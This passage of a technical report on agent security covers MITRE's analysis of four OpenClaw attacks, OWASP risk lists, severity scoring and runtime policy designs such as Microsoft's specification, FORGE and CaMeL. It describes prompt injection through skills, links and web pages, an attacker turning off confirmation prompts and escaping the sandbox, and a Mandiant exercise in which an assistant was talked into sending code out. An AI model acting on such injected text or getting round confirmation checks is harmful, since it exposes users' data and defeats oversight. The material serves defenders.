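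2. A poisoned skill (26 January). Researchers hid a malicious prompt in a skill and shared it on a public registry. Running the skill let them execute any code on the user's system. They also exploited flaws in the registry that made the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.
3. A malicious link (1 February). One click on a crafted link let an attacker reach the agent's local gateway and change its settings. The attacker could then turn off the requests for user confirmation, escape the sandbox and run commands on the host computer.
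4. A malicious web page (3 February). Researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, put an injection in a web page. It imitated the special markers that structure the model's input and made the agent run a script. The script planted instructions in future prompts, so the attacker could keep sending commands from a remote server.

MITRE's analysts matched the incidents to ATLAS techniques and drew the attack paths as a graph. Several steps recurred, including direct and indirect prompt injection, the use of the agent's tools, and changes to its configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls these "chokepoint techniques". The four attacks enter through a control panel, a skill, a link and a web page, so fixing one entry point leaves the other three open. Defending a step that several attacks share can interrupt all of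 them, and may also interrupt later attacks that enter elsewhere. For a team with limited time, this is the best practical argument for mapping incidents to a common catalogue.

The table gives some of the techniques from the investigation, with the evidence and mitigations that MITRE listed at the time.

| Attacker's goal | Technique | Evidence | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Compromise of the AI software supply chain | Realized | Limit the permissions of the agent's tools |
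| Execution | Prompt injection | Demonstrated | Guardrails; restrict tool use on untrusted data |
| Persistence | Poisoning of the agent's context | Demonstrated | Harden memory; separate the agent's components; log its activity |
| Privilege escalation | Escape to the host computer | Demonstrated | Still under investigation |
| Defence evasion | Change to the agent's configuration | Demonstrated | Still under investigation |
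| Exfiltration | Sending data out through a tool | Realized | Human approval; guardrails; restrict tool use on untrusted data |

Changing the configuration was one of the recurring steps, but MITRE had no mitigation for it. Defenders could learn from the investigation where to concentrate, but not yet what to do there. A team could still have worked out a defence from the design, for example by storing the configuration where the agent's own account cannot write.

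MITRE's ranking is also based on only four findings from ten days, which reflect what researchers chose to examine as well as what criminals would do. MITRE uses a technique's maturity to estimate how likely attackers are to use it, and treats the frequent steps as the ones to fix first. Those steps are a reasonable first guess for OpenClaw but a weaker guide for an agent with different tools.

The investigation also traced several techniques to the system's design. MITRE found that one agent both read untrusted input and took high-privilege actions, and that its memory stored web pages alongside users' commands. OpenClaw's community now combines the two approaches in a draft document, *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, which uses ATLAS for the threats and data flow diagrams for the system.

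### OWASP's ten risks for agents

A catalogue with well over a hundred techniques and sub-techniques is a lot for a small team to absorb. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, lists only ten risks. The table shows how each could apply to the accounts-payable agent.

| Risk | What it could mean for the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | A supplier's email replaces the agent's task with the attacker's |
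| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses its permitted reply tool to send out confidential prices |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | An attacker uses the agent's credentials to reach the finance system |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool that the agent depends on contains malicious instructions |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | An attachment leads the agent program to run the attacker's code |
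| 6. Memory and context poisoning | A false note about a supplier affects later invoices |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | If the company adds a second agent, an attacker forges messages between the two |
| 8. Cascading failures | One wrong entry spreads through purchase orders, drafts and replies |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | A clerk releases a fraudulent payment because the agent's explanation sounds convincing |
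| 10. Rogue agents | The agent departs from its intended purpose while appearing to work normally |

More than 100 researchers, practitioners, technology suppliers and user organisations contributed to the list over more than a year, according to OWASP's announcement (2025). A review board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute then evaluated it. John Sotiropoulos, one of the project's leaders, describes the guidance as grounded in real attacks, but the announcement gives no incident count to support the order of the ten risks. The list is best read as the considered judgement of many specialists. Some of them work for companies that sell products against these risks, so they have relevant experience but also a commercial interest.

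A list of risks can include harm that a catalogue of attackers' behaviour leaves out. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) recounts a case from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. An accounting agent entered a loop without being attacked and made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000 and disrupted business transactions. A team that looked only for adversaries could overlook the need for a spending limit.

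The same attack can have different names in different shared lists. A planted false memory is T1 in OWASP's earlier threat guide, "memory and context poisoning" in the Agentic Top 10, and a sub-technique of "AI agent context poisoning" in ATLAS. Someone searching for one of these names could easily miss an incident report that uses another. To reduce this problem, OWASP has released a crosswalk, a table that matches entries in its guidance to those in other frameworks.

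### Checking the experts against incident records

OWASP's older list covers applications built on language models, not only agents. For the 2026 edition, published in early August, the project checked its contributors' ranking against recorded incidents for the first time. OWASP (2026) says it used "thousands of real-world incidents".

Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. He said classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them, or about 86%. The reported weights are 75% for the experts' judgement and 25% for the incident analysis. Invicti, which makes web security scanners, also describes the vote as still the backbone of the list. OWASP's announcement and its download page for the 2026 list confirm the use of incidents,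 but they give neither the weights nor the figure of 6,639.

The table shows six of the ten entries and how they moved.

| Risk | Plain meaning | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Untrusted text acts as instructions | 1 | 1 |
| Excessive agency | The system has more power than its task needs | 6 | 3 |
| Misinformation | People rely on false output | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | The system reveals its instructions or other hidden material | 7, as "system prompt leakage" | 8 |
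| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the searchable stores that supply text to the model | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it | 5 | 10 |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that prompt injection stayed first although the records contain relatively few cases of it. Invicti reports that misinformation, by contrast, ranked far higher in the incident record than in the vote. Attackers may seldom use prompt injection, or victims may seldom recognise and report it, so the low count alone does not show that the experts were wrong to rank it first. A vulnerability database is also a poor place to look for attacks, because it mainly lists flaws in particular products, and many of those flaws have never harmed anyone.

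Excessive agency is the more useful result for people who build agents. In a comment for OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity calls it the risk on which the experts and the record agree most clearly. This agreement supports the design argument for deciding early what an agent can do. Zenity sells controls for agents, but the advice also holds for a team that buys nothing, since removing an unnecessary permission is free.

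### Scoring severity with AIVSS

A rank says which risk is generally worse, but a company needs to know how bad a weakness is in its own agent. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which had reached version 0.8 by 2026, attempts to put a number on this. It starts from CVSS, the standard method for rating software flaws from 0 to 10, and raises that base score for features that make an agent more dangerous. The inputs are:

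- the base score from CVSS version 4.0;
- ten "risk amplification factors", which describe the agent and which the assessor rates with a rubric;
- a threat multiplier;
- a mitigation factor, which adjusts the result for the defences in place.

CVSS has detailed rules, so two assessors scoring the same flaw should reach similar base scores. The ten factors and the mitigation factor leave more to judgement. A company that scores its own agent has a reason to rate its defences favourably, and an optimistic mitigation factor makes a weakness look less urgent.

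The OWASP guide includes a caveat about ordinal and interval scales. An ordinal scale puts ratings in order without fixing the distance between them. In a simplified example, an assessor gives a feature 0 points if it is absent, 1 if partial and 2 if full. An agent with three partial features scores 3 and an agent with one full feature scores 2, so the first looks riskier. If a full feature is worth 4 points instead, the scores become 3 and 4, and the order reverses although neither agent has changed. A team can use these scores to compare weaknesses that the same people scored with the same rubric, but the scores don't measure the probability or cost of an attack.

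AIVSS also has its own list of ten core risks, which OWASP ranks by expert-assessed severity. Tool misuse comes first and manipulation of the agent's goals and instructions comes last, while the Agentic Top 10 starts with goal hijack. The two rankings can be reconciled because hijacking an agent's goal often causes harm through a misused tool, and an assessor may count that harm under either heading. Still, a company that funded defenses against only the top three risks would spend its money differently depending on which list it used. An appendix to the guide maps one list to the other.

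### Catalogues of controls

Once a team has named and ranked its risks, it can look up defences in a catalogue of controls. NIST publishes a large one, Special Publication 800-53, for information systems in general. In August 2025 it proposed overlays for AI, each of which selects controls from the main catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. The proposal includes separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. An organisation that already follows the main catalogue can use the overlays to extend its existing work. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also begun an initiative on standards for agents, including their security and identity.

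The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix (2025) has 243 control objectives in 18 domains. It covers much more than attacks on agents, and companies can use it to question suppliers as well as assess themselves. An objective in such a matrix describes a result, such as limiting access to what a job requires. For the accounts-payable agent, somebody must still turn that into an account that can create a draft payment but cannot release one.

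### Whether the record comes too late

Critics object that a team guided by recorded attacks will prepare for old attacks and miss new ones. The problem is worse when software relies on the record, because tools that match activity on a computer to ATT&CK can recognise only what somebody has already written a rule for. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) reports that in practice such rules cover only a fraction of ATT&CK's techniques.

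Anthropic's security researchers matched real misuse of AI to ATT&CK and concluded that the catalogue does not fully capture what makes attackers with AI dangerous (Guru, Moix and Klein, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, 2026). They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 (IT-Online, *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats*, 2026). The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques hardly distinguished the two groups. The study concerns people who attack with AI rather than people who attack agents, but it shows that a catalogue can describe each step of an attack and still miss the significance of the whole.

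MITRE's reply is partly that it can publish quickly. It dated its OpenClaw report 9 February 2026, six days after the last of the four findings, and has set up a process for further rapid reports. ATLAS also includes techniques that only researchers have demonstrated, which can warn defenders before criminals use them. For example, researchers demonstrated the poisoned skill on 26 January, and in February VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, found malicious skills in circulation that carried backdoors and credential-stealing software. The demonstration came before a real attack, but by a few weeks at most, so a company that reviewed its threat model every quarter could have missed the warning.

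New attacks tend to reuse old steps. MITRE found that the techniques in the OpenClaw incidents were fairly mature, since researchers or attackers had already shown that they worked elsewhere. The combination and the product were new. Someone who had prepared for prompt injection and tool misuse would have had some protection against these attacks before anyone had described them. This argument doesn't hold for a new technique, and even a familiar one can get past a control that defines it too narrowly.

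Mandiant's testers showed the second problem in an exercise that Help Net Security describes. They persuaded a company's internal assistant that it was part of an authorised security test, and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. The assistant copied sensitive code from the company's repositories and sent it there. ATLAS already included sending data out through an agent's own tool. The company had a list of approved domains, but GitHub was on it, so the company could have distinguished the testers' repository from its own only by checking which account would receive the code.

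## The case for enforcing rules on every action

Advocates of enforcing rules on every action assume that an attacker will sometimes manipulate the model, so they have a policy engine outside the model decide whether to allow each action. An injected instruction can then change which actions the model attempts, but the policy engine still blocks any that the rules forbid.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything. The enforcing program only has to judge the action that the agent proposes, so the defence doesn't depend on modelling why the agent obeyed a malicious document or on recognising the attacker's wording.

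Both governments and vendors support this position. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) cites a joint advisory from American and allied cybersecurity agencies that recommends checking policy at every tool call rather than once at startup. It also cites Microsoft and Cisco products that check policy at the same point.

### The reference monitor

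The principle is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was a report to the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. Existing defences focused on keeping outsiders away from the machine, but Anderson's panel was more worried about a malicious user who had legitimate access and could write programs. An agent that has read an injected instruction is in a similar position because it has access to the company's systems and an outsider is giving it orders.

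The panel proposed the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. Anderson drew the list as a matrix, with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells. The accounts-payable agent's row might contain "read" under the order database and "create draft" under the finance system.

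Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea:

- It must always be invoked. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can alter the mechanism can also alter its decisions.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates this with being capable of proof.

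He showed how a real system failed all three. A Honeywell computer of the time confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system ran without that limit, even when it was working for a user. If the operating system itself counted as the reference monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

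### Applying the requirements to an agent

An agent meets the "always invoked" requirement only if every route to the outside world passes through a check. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* notes that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has no built-in policy check before a call runs, so developers have to add one. A tool that runs commands makes full coverage harder, because an agent may be able to use it to send email without triggering the rule attached to its email tool. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* describes its engine as the single point through which all "governed" actions flow, but a team has to find out for itself which actions are not governed.

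Attackers can tamper with the rules even when they are stored outside the model. An injected instruction may lead the agent to use a tool that edits the policy engine's configuration. In the OpenClaw investigation, the attacker behind the malicious link changed settings to turn off requests for user confirmation. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee does not cover policies that let an agent modify the policy or the program that enforces it. A team can keep the rules where the agent can't change them, and can also run the check in a separate process.

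The model can't enforce the rules because it doesn't meet the size requirement. Nobody can establish how a language model will respond to every possible prompt, but two people can read twenty rules in an afternoon and test each one. This advantage shrinks when a rule depends on a classifier's judgement, such as whether a document is confidential, because people can verify the rule but not the judgement.

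Anderson also assumed that the system always knew which user it was serving. With agents, a person may delegate a task to one agent, which passes part of it to another. Ordinary policy engines usually look only at the most recent caller, according to Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*. Tallam would keep the whole chain of delegation and give the last agent only the rights that everyone in the chain holds:

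effective rights = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

Here each C is the set of unexpired rights held by one party in the chain. Under this rule, Hardy's compiler couldn't have overwritten the billing file, because the user had no right to write to it. It also couldn't have saved its usage statistics while acting for that user, so it would have needed a separate way to act for itself. Tallam argues for the property from the structure of the design but does not prove it formally.

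### How a policy engine decides

A policy engine bases its decision on a structured description of the request. Two widely used engines are Open Policy Agent, which uses rules written in the Rego language, and Amazon's Cedar. For the accounts-payable agent, the description might include the tool's name, the amount and the purchase order number. A rule might allow a draft payment if it doesn't exceed the amount on the order. Given the same rules and description, the engine always gives the same answer.

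Ordinary software usually checks whether an account may use a resource. Microsoft argues that this check is too narrow for agents, and gives the example of an agent that can post to Slack. Posting a meeting summary is harmless, but posting becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. The credential and the tool are the same in both cases, so only the agent's earlier actions distinguish them.

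Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) put this in a general form. They define a policy as a function of four things:

policy(agent's identity, path so far, proposed action, state of the organisation) → probability of a violation

The path is the sequence of steps the agent has already taken. Ordinary access control is a special case that doesn't use the path. The function is deterministic, but it returns a probability, so a company still has to choose how much risk is enough to stop an action.

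A general-purpose engine could evaluate such a rule given the right information. But it has no built-in model of an agent's loop, so it cannot determine when the agent program should call it, what context the program should send, or how the program should carry out the decision.

### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

Microsoft designed its Agent Control Specification to fill that gap. A developer writes a configuration file, called a manifest, that specifies which rules the host (the program that runs the agent) applies at which points in the loop. The table lists the eight interception points, which Microsoft calls "intervention points", with a possible use of each in the accounts-payable agent.

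| Point | When the check runs | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Agent startup | Before a session begins | Refuse to start if someone has added an unapproved tool |
| Input | When a request arrives | Reject a request from an unknown account |
| Before a model call | Before the model receives the prompt | Remove bank details that the task doesn't need |
| After a model call | Before the host acts on the model's response | Stop a response that names an unknown tool |
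| Before a tool call | Before the tool runs | Refuse a payment to an unfamiliar bank account |
| After a tool call | Before the result enters the prompt | Mark a supplier's email as untrusted |
| Output | Before the final response leaves the agent | Remove confidential prices |
| Agent shutdown | Before the session closes | Save a summary for auditors |

At each point, the software builds a standard input for the policy engine. It contains:

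- the name of the interception point;
- the policy target, which is the item to check, such as the arguments of a tool call;
- the snapshot, which is the wider context from the host and may include the user's role, earlier tool calls and approvals;
- annotations, which are findings from classifiers, language models or outside services;
- facts about the tool, such as its name and the level of sensitive data it may handle.

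Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* works through an agent that must not email outsiders. A call that breaks the rule goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes to send the message "Hello." to partner@example.net.
2. Before running the email tool, the host sends the specification's software a snapshot with the tool's name and arguments.
3. The software looks up the manifest, which assigns an email policy to this point, and passes the arguments to the policy engine.
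4. The engine tests three conditions: that the check comes before a tool call, that the tool is the email tool, and that the address ends in "@example.net". All three hold.
5. The engine returns "deny" with the reason that the recipient is external.
6. The host doesn't run the tool, so no message leaves.

The denial works as intended, but the rule is weaker than its description. It allows everything by default and blocks only one outside domain, so a message to any other outside domain would go through. A real company would do better to deny every recipient except addresses at its own domain. The accounts-payable agent would need a different rule because its job includes writing to suppliers. That rule could allow a reply only to the address on file for the supplier whose invoice the agent is handling.

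#### Verdicts and failures

Microsoft originally defined four verdicts and a separate set of effects for redacting text. The *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, which documents the version built into Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, replaces those effects with a fifth verdict, "transform". In the tutorial, this verdict replaces an email's text with a version that hides the tracking token, and the host sends the altered message. With "warn", the action goes ahead and the host records or displays a warning. With "escalate", the host must send the decision to an approval system and block the action if none is available.

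The software also fails closed, meaning it denies the action when something goes wrong with the check. The tutorial demonstrates this by pointing the manifest at a field that doesn't exist, which causes the software to deny the call. It also denies the call if the manifest is malformed or the policy engine doesn't respond. Failing closed doesn't protect against a missing rule, however. In the email example, a message to an outsider at an unlisted domain causes no error, and the default rule allows it.

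Failing closed can also interrupt legitimate work. If the policy engine stopped responding on the day a company paid its suppliers, the accounts-payable agent could not draft any payments. Most companies would accept that interruption for payments, but perhaps not for an agent that monitors a hospital's equipment.

#### Session history comes from the host

The specification's software keeps no memory between checks. If a rule depends on something the agent did earlier, the host has to record it and include it in the snapshot. In the Slack example, the host must record that the agent read a confidential document. If the snapshot omits this, the engine receives the same description as it would for a harmless post and may allow the call.

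Microsoft supports such rules with labels on data. The host tracks where data came from and supplies the labels, the manifest lists what each tool may handle, and a rule compares the two. A verdict can also return labels for the host to store with new data. The host is still responsible for the tracking, so a tracking error can cause a correct rule to fail.

This arrangement lets a tester save a snapshot, run it again and expect the same verdict, provided that any classifiers give the same findings. Microsoft also uses shared tests to confirm that versions of its software for different programming languages agree. But Tallam calls packing session history into the input of a stateless engine a "correctness and performance pathology", and proposes that the component making the decision keep the history itself. In both designs, some component has to observe everything relevant, which is Anderson's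 first requirement.

The specification was in public preview in June 2026, and Microsoft warned that details of the manifest and the programming interfaces might change before general release.

### The Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard, a different project with the same initials, appeared a few days earlier. It is an open specification for connecting agents to security products from different vendors. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) dates the standard's public release, version 0.1.0, to 27 May 2026. Fogel works for Pillar Security, which sells runtime protection for agents and is one of the standard's founding contributors.

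The problem it addresses is that an agent may start in a programmer's editor, call an outside tool and then write to a web application. Each product on that route may have controls of its own, and they stop at the product's edge. The standard gives vendors a common interface, but each vendor decides how to build the control behind it. It has three layers:

- Instrument. The host runs a hook, which is a call to outside software, before an action takes effect. The hook sends the tool, its arguments, the agent's identity and earlier turns to a separate "Guardian Agent". The Guardian Agent may permit, deny, modify or defer the action, or ask about it.
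- Trace. The host records the agent's decisions in OpenTelemetry and OCSF, two formats that many companies' monitoring systems already accept.
- Inspect. The host maintains a live inventory of the agent's models, tools, memory stores and knowledge sources, and updates it as they change.

The inventory addresses a weakness of rules written in advance. If a supplier replaces an approved tool without changing its name, a rule that mentions only the name would still allow it, but a live inventory could reveal the change.

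The standard's hooks cover some steps that have no dedicated point in Microsoft's specification. Fogel lists memory reads, memory writes and the creation of sub-agents, and the launch announcement on Business Wire adds the move from planning to execution. For the accounts-payable agent, a hook on memory writes could stop the agent from storing a false note about a supplier. A host using Microsoft's specification could check the same write only if it exposed the write as a tool call or added its own check.

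| | Agent Control Specification | Agent Control Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Steward | Microsoft | OWASP |
| Public introduction | 2 June 2026 | 27 May 2026 |
| Main purpose | Give one team's policies a common format and a working decision program | Give different vendors' controls a common interface |
| Place of the checks | Eight interception points | Hooks across the session, including memory and sub-agents |
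| Possible decisions | Allow, warn, deny, escalate, transform | Permit, deny, modify, ask, defer |

The standard's contributors have since donated it to OWASP. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes it as part of the foundation's GenAI Security Project. A deployment can adopt a small mandatory core and leave out the optional layers, such as tracking where data came from, so a vendor's claim to support the standard doesn't establish which checks its product performs. The name "Guardian Agent" also doesn't specify what makes the decision. If a vendor used a language model to make it, the decision would again depend on software that nobody can fully verify.

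### Rules over a graph of past events

Both control specifications define where a check runs but not which rules it applies. Palumbo and colleagues focus on rules that depend on everything that may have influenced an action. Their system, FORGE, records an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results as points in a graph. An arrow from one event to another means the first may have influenced the second.

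A graph is more precise than a log when several agents work at once. A log may show that one agent read a secret file just before another sent an email, even though no information passed between them. In the graph, no chain of arrows connects the two events, so a rule about leaks does not apply. It would apply if the first agent had sent the second a message in between, because the message would connect the two events.

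In the paper's running example, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor. The document contains an injected instruction. After reading it, the agent reads a sensitive internal file and tries to email an outside address. Each step is allowed on its own, but the combination of untrusted text, sensitive data and an outside recipient is dangerous.

FORGE expresses such combinations in Datalog, a rule language that computer scientists first developed for querying databases. Three of the rules, in the notation of logic, are:

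- Tainted(e) ← UntrustedInput(e)
- Tainted(e) ← DependsOn(e, e′) ∧ Tainted(e′)
- Deny(a) ← ExternalSend(a) ∧ Tainted(a) ∧ HasSecret(a)

The arrow means "if" and the symbol ∧ means "and". Under the first rule, an event is tainted if it is untrusted input. Under the second, an event is also tainted if it depends on a tainted one, so the taint spreads along the graph through any number of steps. Two similar rules spread the label for secret data. The last rule denies an action that sends information outside and carries both labels.

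When the agent proposes the email, FORGE pauses the call until the graph contains everything the email may depend on. It then gathers facts about the action, the agent's identity and the relevant part of the graph, and passes them to a Datalog engine. The engine follows the arrows back from the email to the vendor's document and the secret file, derives both labels and returns a denial. If one rule allows an action and another denies it, the denial takes precedence. The agent receives an explanation and can try another way to finish its task.

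The choice of Datalog matters because the agent has to wait for an answer. The form of Datalog that FORGE uses always reaches a result on a finite set of facts, and only one result is possible. Developers can also check the rules for contradictions and duplicates before deployment.

FORGE's guarantee holds only if the system intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and the facts describe events and their dependencies faithfully. Labels are a likely point of failure because Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false. A document that nobody has labelled as untrusted therefore counts as trusted, and the email rule lets its influence through. But if a rule requires approval, an unrecorded approval counts as missing, and the action stops. Rules that require positive proof are therefore safer when records are incomplete.

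Another difficulty is that FORGE can't detect which parts of a prompt influenced the model, so it treats each response as depending on every message in the prompt. This would make the email rule too strict for the accounts-payable agent. Once the agent had read a supplier's email, which is untrusted, and then a purchase order, which may be confidential, the rule would block every reply to the supplier, including a simple acknowledgement. To avoid this, the team could give that supplier's own purchase orders a different label and start a new session for each case. Palumbo and colleagues found that their rules reduced the number of tasks an agent completed on one security benchmark, though by less than the stricter policy they used for comparison.

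### CaMeL: planning before reading untrusted data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that tracks individual pieces of data instead of whole prompts. According to Tallam, CaMeL works out from the trusted request both the control flow, which is the order of the steps, and the data flow, which is the route each value takes between them.

The design uses two language models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program to fulfil it, without reading the emails or documents that the program will fetch. A quarantined model reads that material and extracts values from it, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from and who may receive it. In the accounts-payable agent, this could work as follows:

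1. A clerk asks the agent to process the new invoices.
2. The privileged model writes a program. It fetches each email, extracts the invoice number, amount and bank account, looks up the order, drafts a payment if the amounts match, and sends a standard acknowledgement.
3. One email contains an instruction to send the company's list of suppliers to a stranger. The quarantined model reads it while extracting the invoice details.
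4. That model may follow the instruction, but it can only return values for the fields. The program has no step that sends a list of suppliers, and nothing in an email can add one.
5. Before drafting the payment, the interpreter checks the origin of the bank account number. A policy could refuse any number that came from an email instead of the finance system.

The last step is necessary because a fixed plan can still run on false data. An attacker who can't add a step can still supply a false bank account or trick the quarantined model into returning a wrong amount. CaMeL attaches tags, which it calls capabilities, to values so that a policy can restrict how the program uses them. An acknowledgement that contains only a standard phrase and an invoice number carries only those values' tags, so CaMeL doesn't block it unnecessarily the way FORGE's rule would.

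CaMeL makes an agent less flexible, so it suits tasks whose steps are predictable from the request. If a supplier's email raises a dispute about a delivery, the program may have no branch for it, and letting the email determine the next step would reintroduce the risk CaMeL is meant to prevent. Developers also have to build the agent around the two models and the interpreter, whereas FORGE attaches to an existing agent without changing how the model plans.

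Tallam's later architecture also checks plans, but protects the agent by limiting its authority. An injected instruction may influence the plan, but the system refuses any plan that needs rights the chain of delegation doesn't contain. The system can intervene at seven points, from forming the plan to writing the audit record. It can allow, deny, pause, modify or defer an action, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's rights, or reverse an action that has already taken effect. An agent can change its plan more freely than under CaMeL, but an attacker can still misuse any right the agent legitimately holds. Tallam has tested the core of the policy engine, but not the full system on a live agent benchmark.

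### Who writes the rules

All of these designs need someone to write their rules, which can take substantial work. Palumbo and colleagues translated the policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop into rules. Each policy was hundreds of lines long and covered topics such as cancellations, refunds and payments. One rule stops an agent from booking baggage that the customer didn't request. Others track, across several tool calls, how the customer originally paid for each order.

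A simple rule language makes individual rules easier to write. AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun published in 2025, gives each rule three parts: an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and a response. When the accounts-payable agent drafts a payment, for example, a rule could check whether the bank account is new and, if so, have a clerk inspect the draft. Other responses include stopping the action, substituting a different one, or having the model reconsider. Having the model reconsider is the weakest response against an attacker because it gives part of the decision back to the model.

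Some company policies require more than allowing or denying an action. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an agent that may install software on a company's computer but must then notify the head of security. Rego and Cedar have no built-in way to express such a duty, so a policy author has to write a separate rule that checks whether the notice was sent. Their prototype, AgenticRei, attaches the duty to the permission. The agent must send the notice by a deadline, and AgenticRei raises an alarm if it doesn't arrive. AgenticRei can therefore block an installation that isn't permitted, but it detects a missing notice only after the deadline.

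Advocates of enforcement have two replies to the objection that rules take too much work. The first is that companies can reuse rules. Microsoft's toolkit includes libraries of standard rules in Rego and Cedar, and one manifest can inherit from another, so a security team could write a general policy once and each agent's developers would add only the rules specific to their agent. The second is that one rule can cover a whole class of things, as in AgenticRei. A ban on reading protected health information automatically covers a child's cancer records if the company's data model lists them as a kind of health record. Somebody still has to maintain that model, and the rule won't cover a record that is in the wrong class.

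Reuse works best for rules that many companies share, such as a ban on sending passwords to outsiders. It helps less with facts that only one company has. For example, no standard library can give the accounts-payable agent a list of suppliers' bank accounts or of the people who may approve changes to them.

A language model can also draft the rules from a company's written policies, as FORGE's translator does. This differs from trusting a model with the actions because the model drafts the rules before the agent runs, when an attacker's email is not in its prompt, and people can take as long as they like to inspect the draft. Once they approve it, the engine applies the same text every time.

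Palumbo and colleagues don't claim that the translation is reliable. A model may leave out a condition, invent a rule or misread a requirement. If it dropped the condition about untrusted input from the email rule, the agent could no longer send confidential data to anyone outside, even when the user had good reason to ask for it. If it added a condition, some leaks would get through. The researchers therefore check that every relevant requirement has at least one rule (coverage) and that the written policy justifies every rule (faithfulness). A check may fail because the translation is wrong or because the policy is ambiguous, and someone then has to revise the rules before using them.

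Neither check can find a danger that the written policy does not cover. Suppose the accounts-payable agent may draft a payment if the amount matches the purchase order and the bank account matches the one in the finance system. A criminal impersonating a supplier could persuade an employee to change the account number there. The next invoice would then satisfy both conditions, and the policy engine would allow the agent to draft a payment to the criminal.

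## The case for monitoring behaviour and responding

The payment to the criminal's account would break no rule, because suppliers do change banks and a company can't forbid all payments to new account numbers. But the finance system would show that the number had changed that week and that this was the first invoice since. Someone who noticed both facts could phone the supplier before a clerk released the money. Advocates of monitoring expect many harms to come from actions like this, which break no rule but look suspicious in context. Infosecurity Magazine's *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security*, an opinion article, argues that the most damaging cases often involve an agent doing something it was "technically allowed to do".

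Sometimes the harm comes from the order of the steps. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Barclays, describes an agent that researches a market, consults a client, assesses the risk and makes a trade. The agent is allowed to take each step, but the bank's policy requires independent approval between the analysis and the trade, and nobody gave it. Anyone who foresees this sequence can write a rule against it, and a system like FORGE could enforce that rule.

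However, a policy engine has nothing to check when the harm comes from what an agent fails to do. In another of the paper's examples, an agent that watches for breaches of trading thresholds begins to raise fewer alerts, although its stated goal hasn't changed. A missing alert isn't a forbidden action, so somebody would have to compare the agent's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour to notice the change.

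### What to record

After an incident, an investigator has to establish which agent acted and for whom, what it had read, what it asked a tool to do, what the tool returned, what the policy engine decided and who approved the action. The two formats that the Agent Control Standard uses for its traces, OpenTelemetry and the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), can record most of this information. OpenTelemetry creates a timed record, called a span, for each operation, and the spans from one run share a trace ID. OCSF gives security events a common structure.

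OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for a tool call, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent. Kubernetes is an open-source project for running software across many servers. Its proposal *Observability in Agentic Networking* adds the policy decision and the person who delegated the task. OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF* maps agents' tool calls to OCSF. The table shows an invented event in which the accounts-payable agent drafts a payment after reading a supplier's email.

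| What to record | Example | OpenTelemetry field | Place in OWASP's OCSF layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | ap-agent, version 3.2 | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | `actor.user`, with the type "AI Agent" |
| Person it acts for | clerk-17 | `user.id` (Kubernetes proposal) | Custom field |
| Session | case-0412 | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | `actor.session` |
| Input source | Email 88213 from the supplier | Custom field | Custom field |
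| Tool | create_draft | `gen_ai.tool.name` | `api.operation` |
| Arguments | Order 7731, £4,200, account ending 0192 | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` (optional) | Agent details under `unmapped` |
| Result | Draft 5512 created | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` (optional) | `api.response` and details under `unmapped` |
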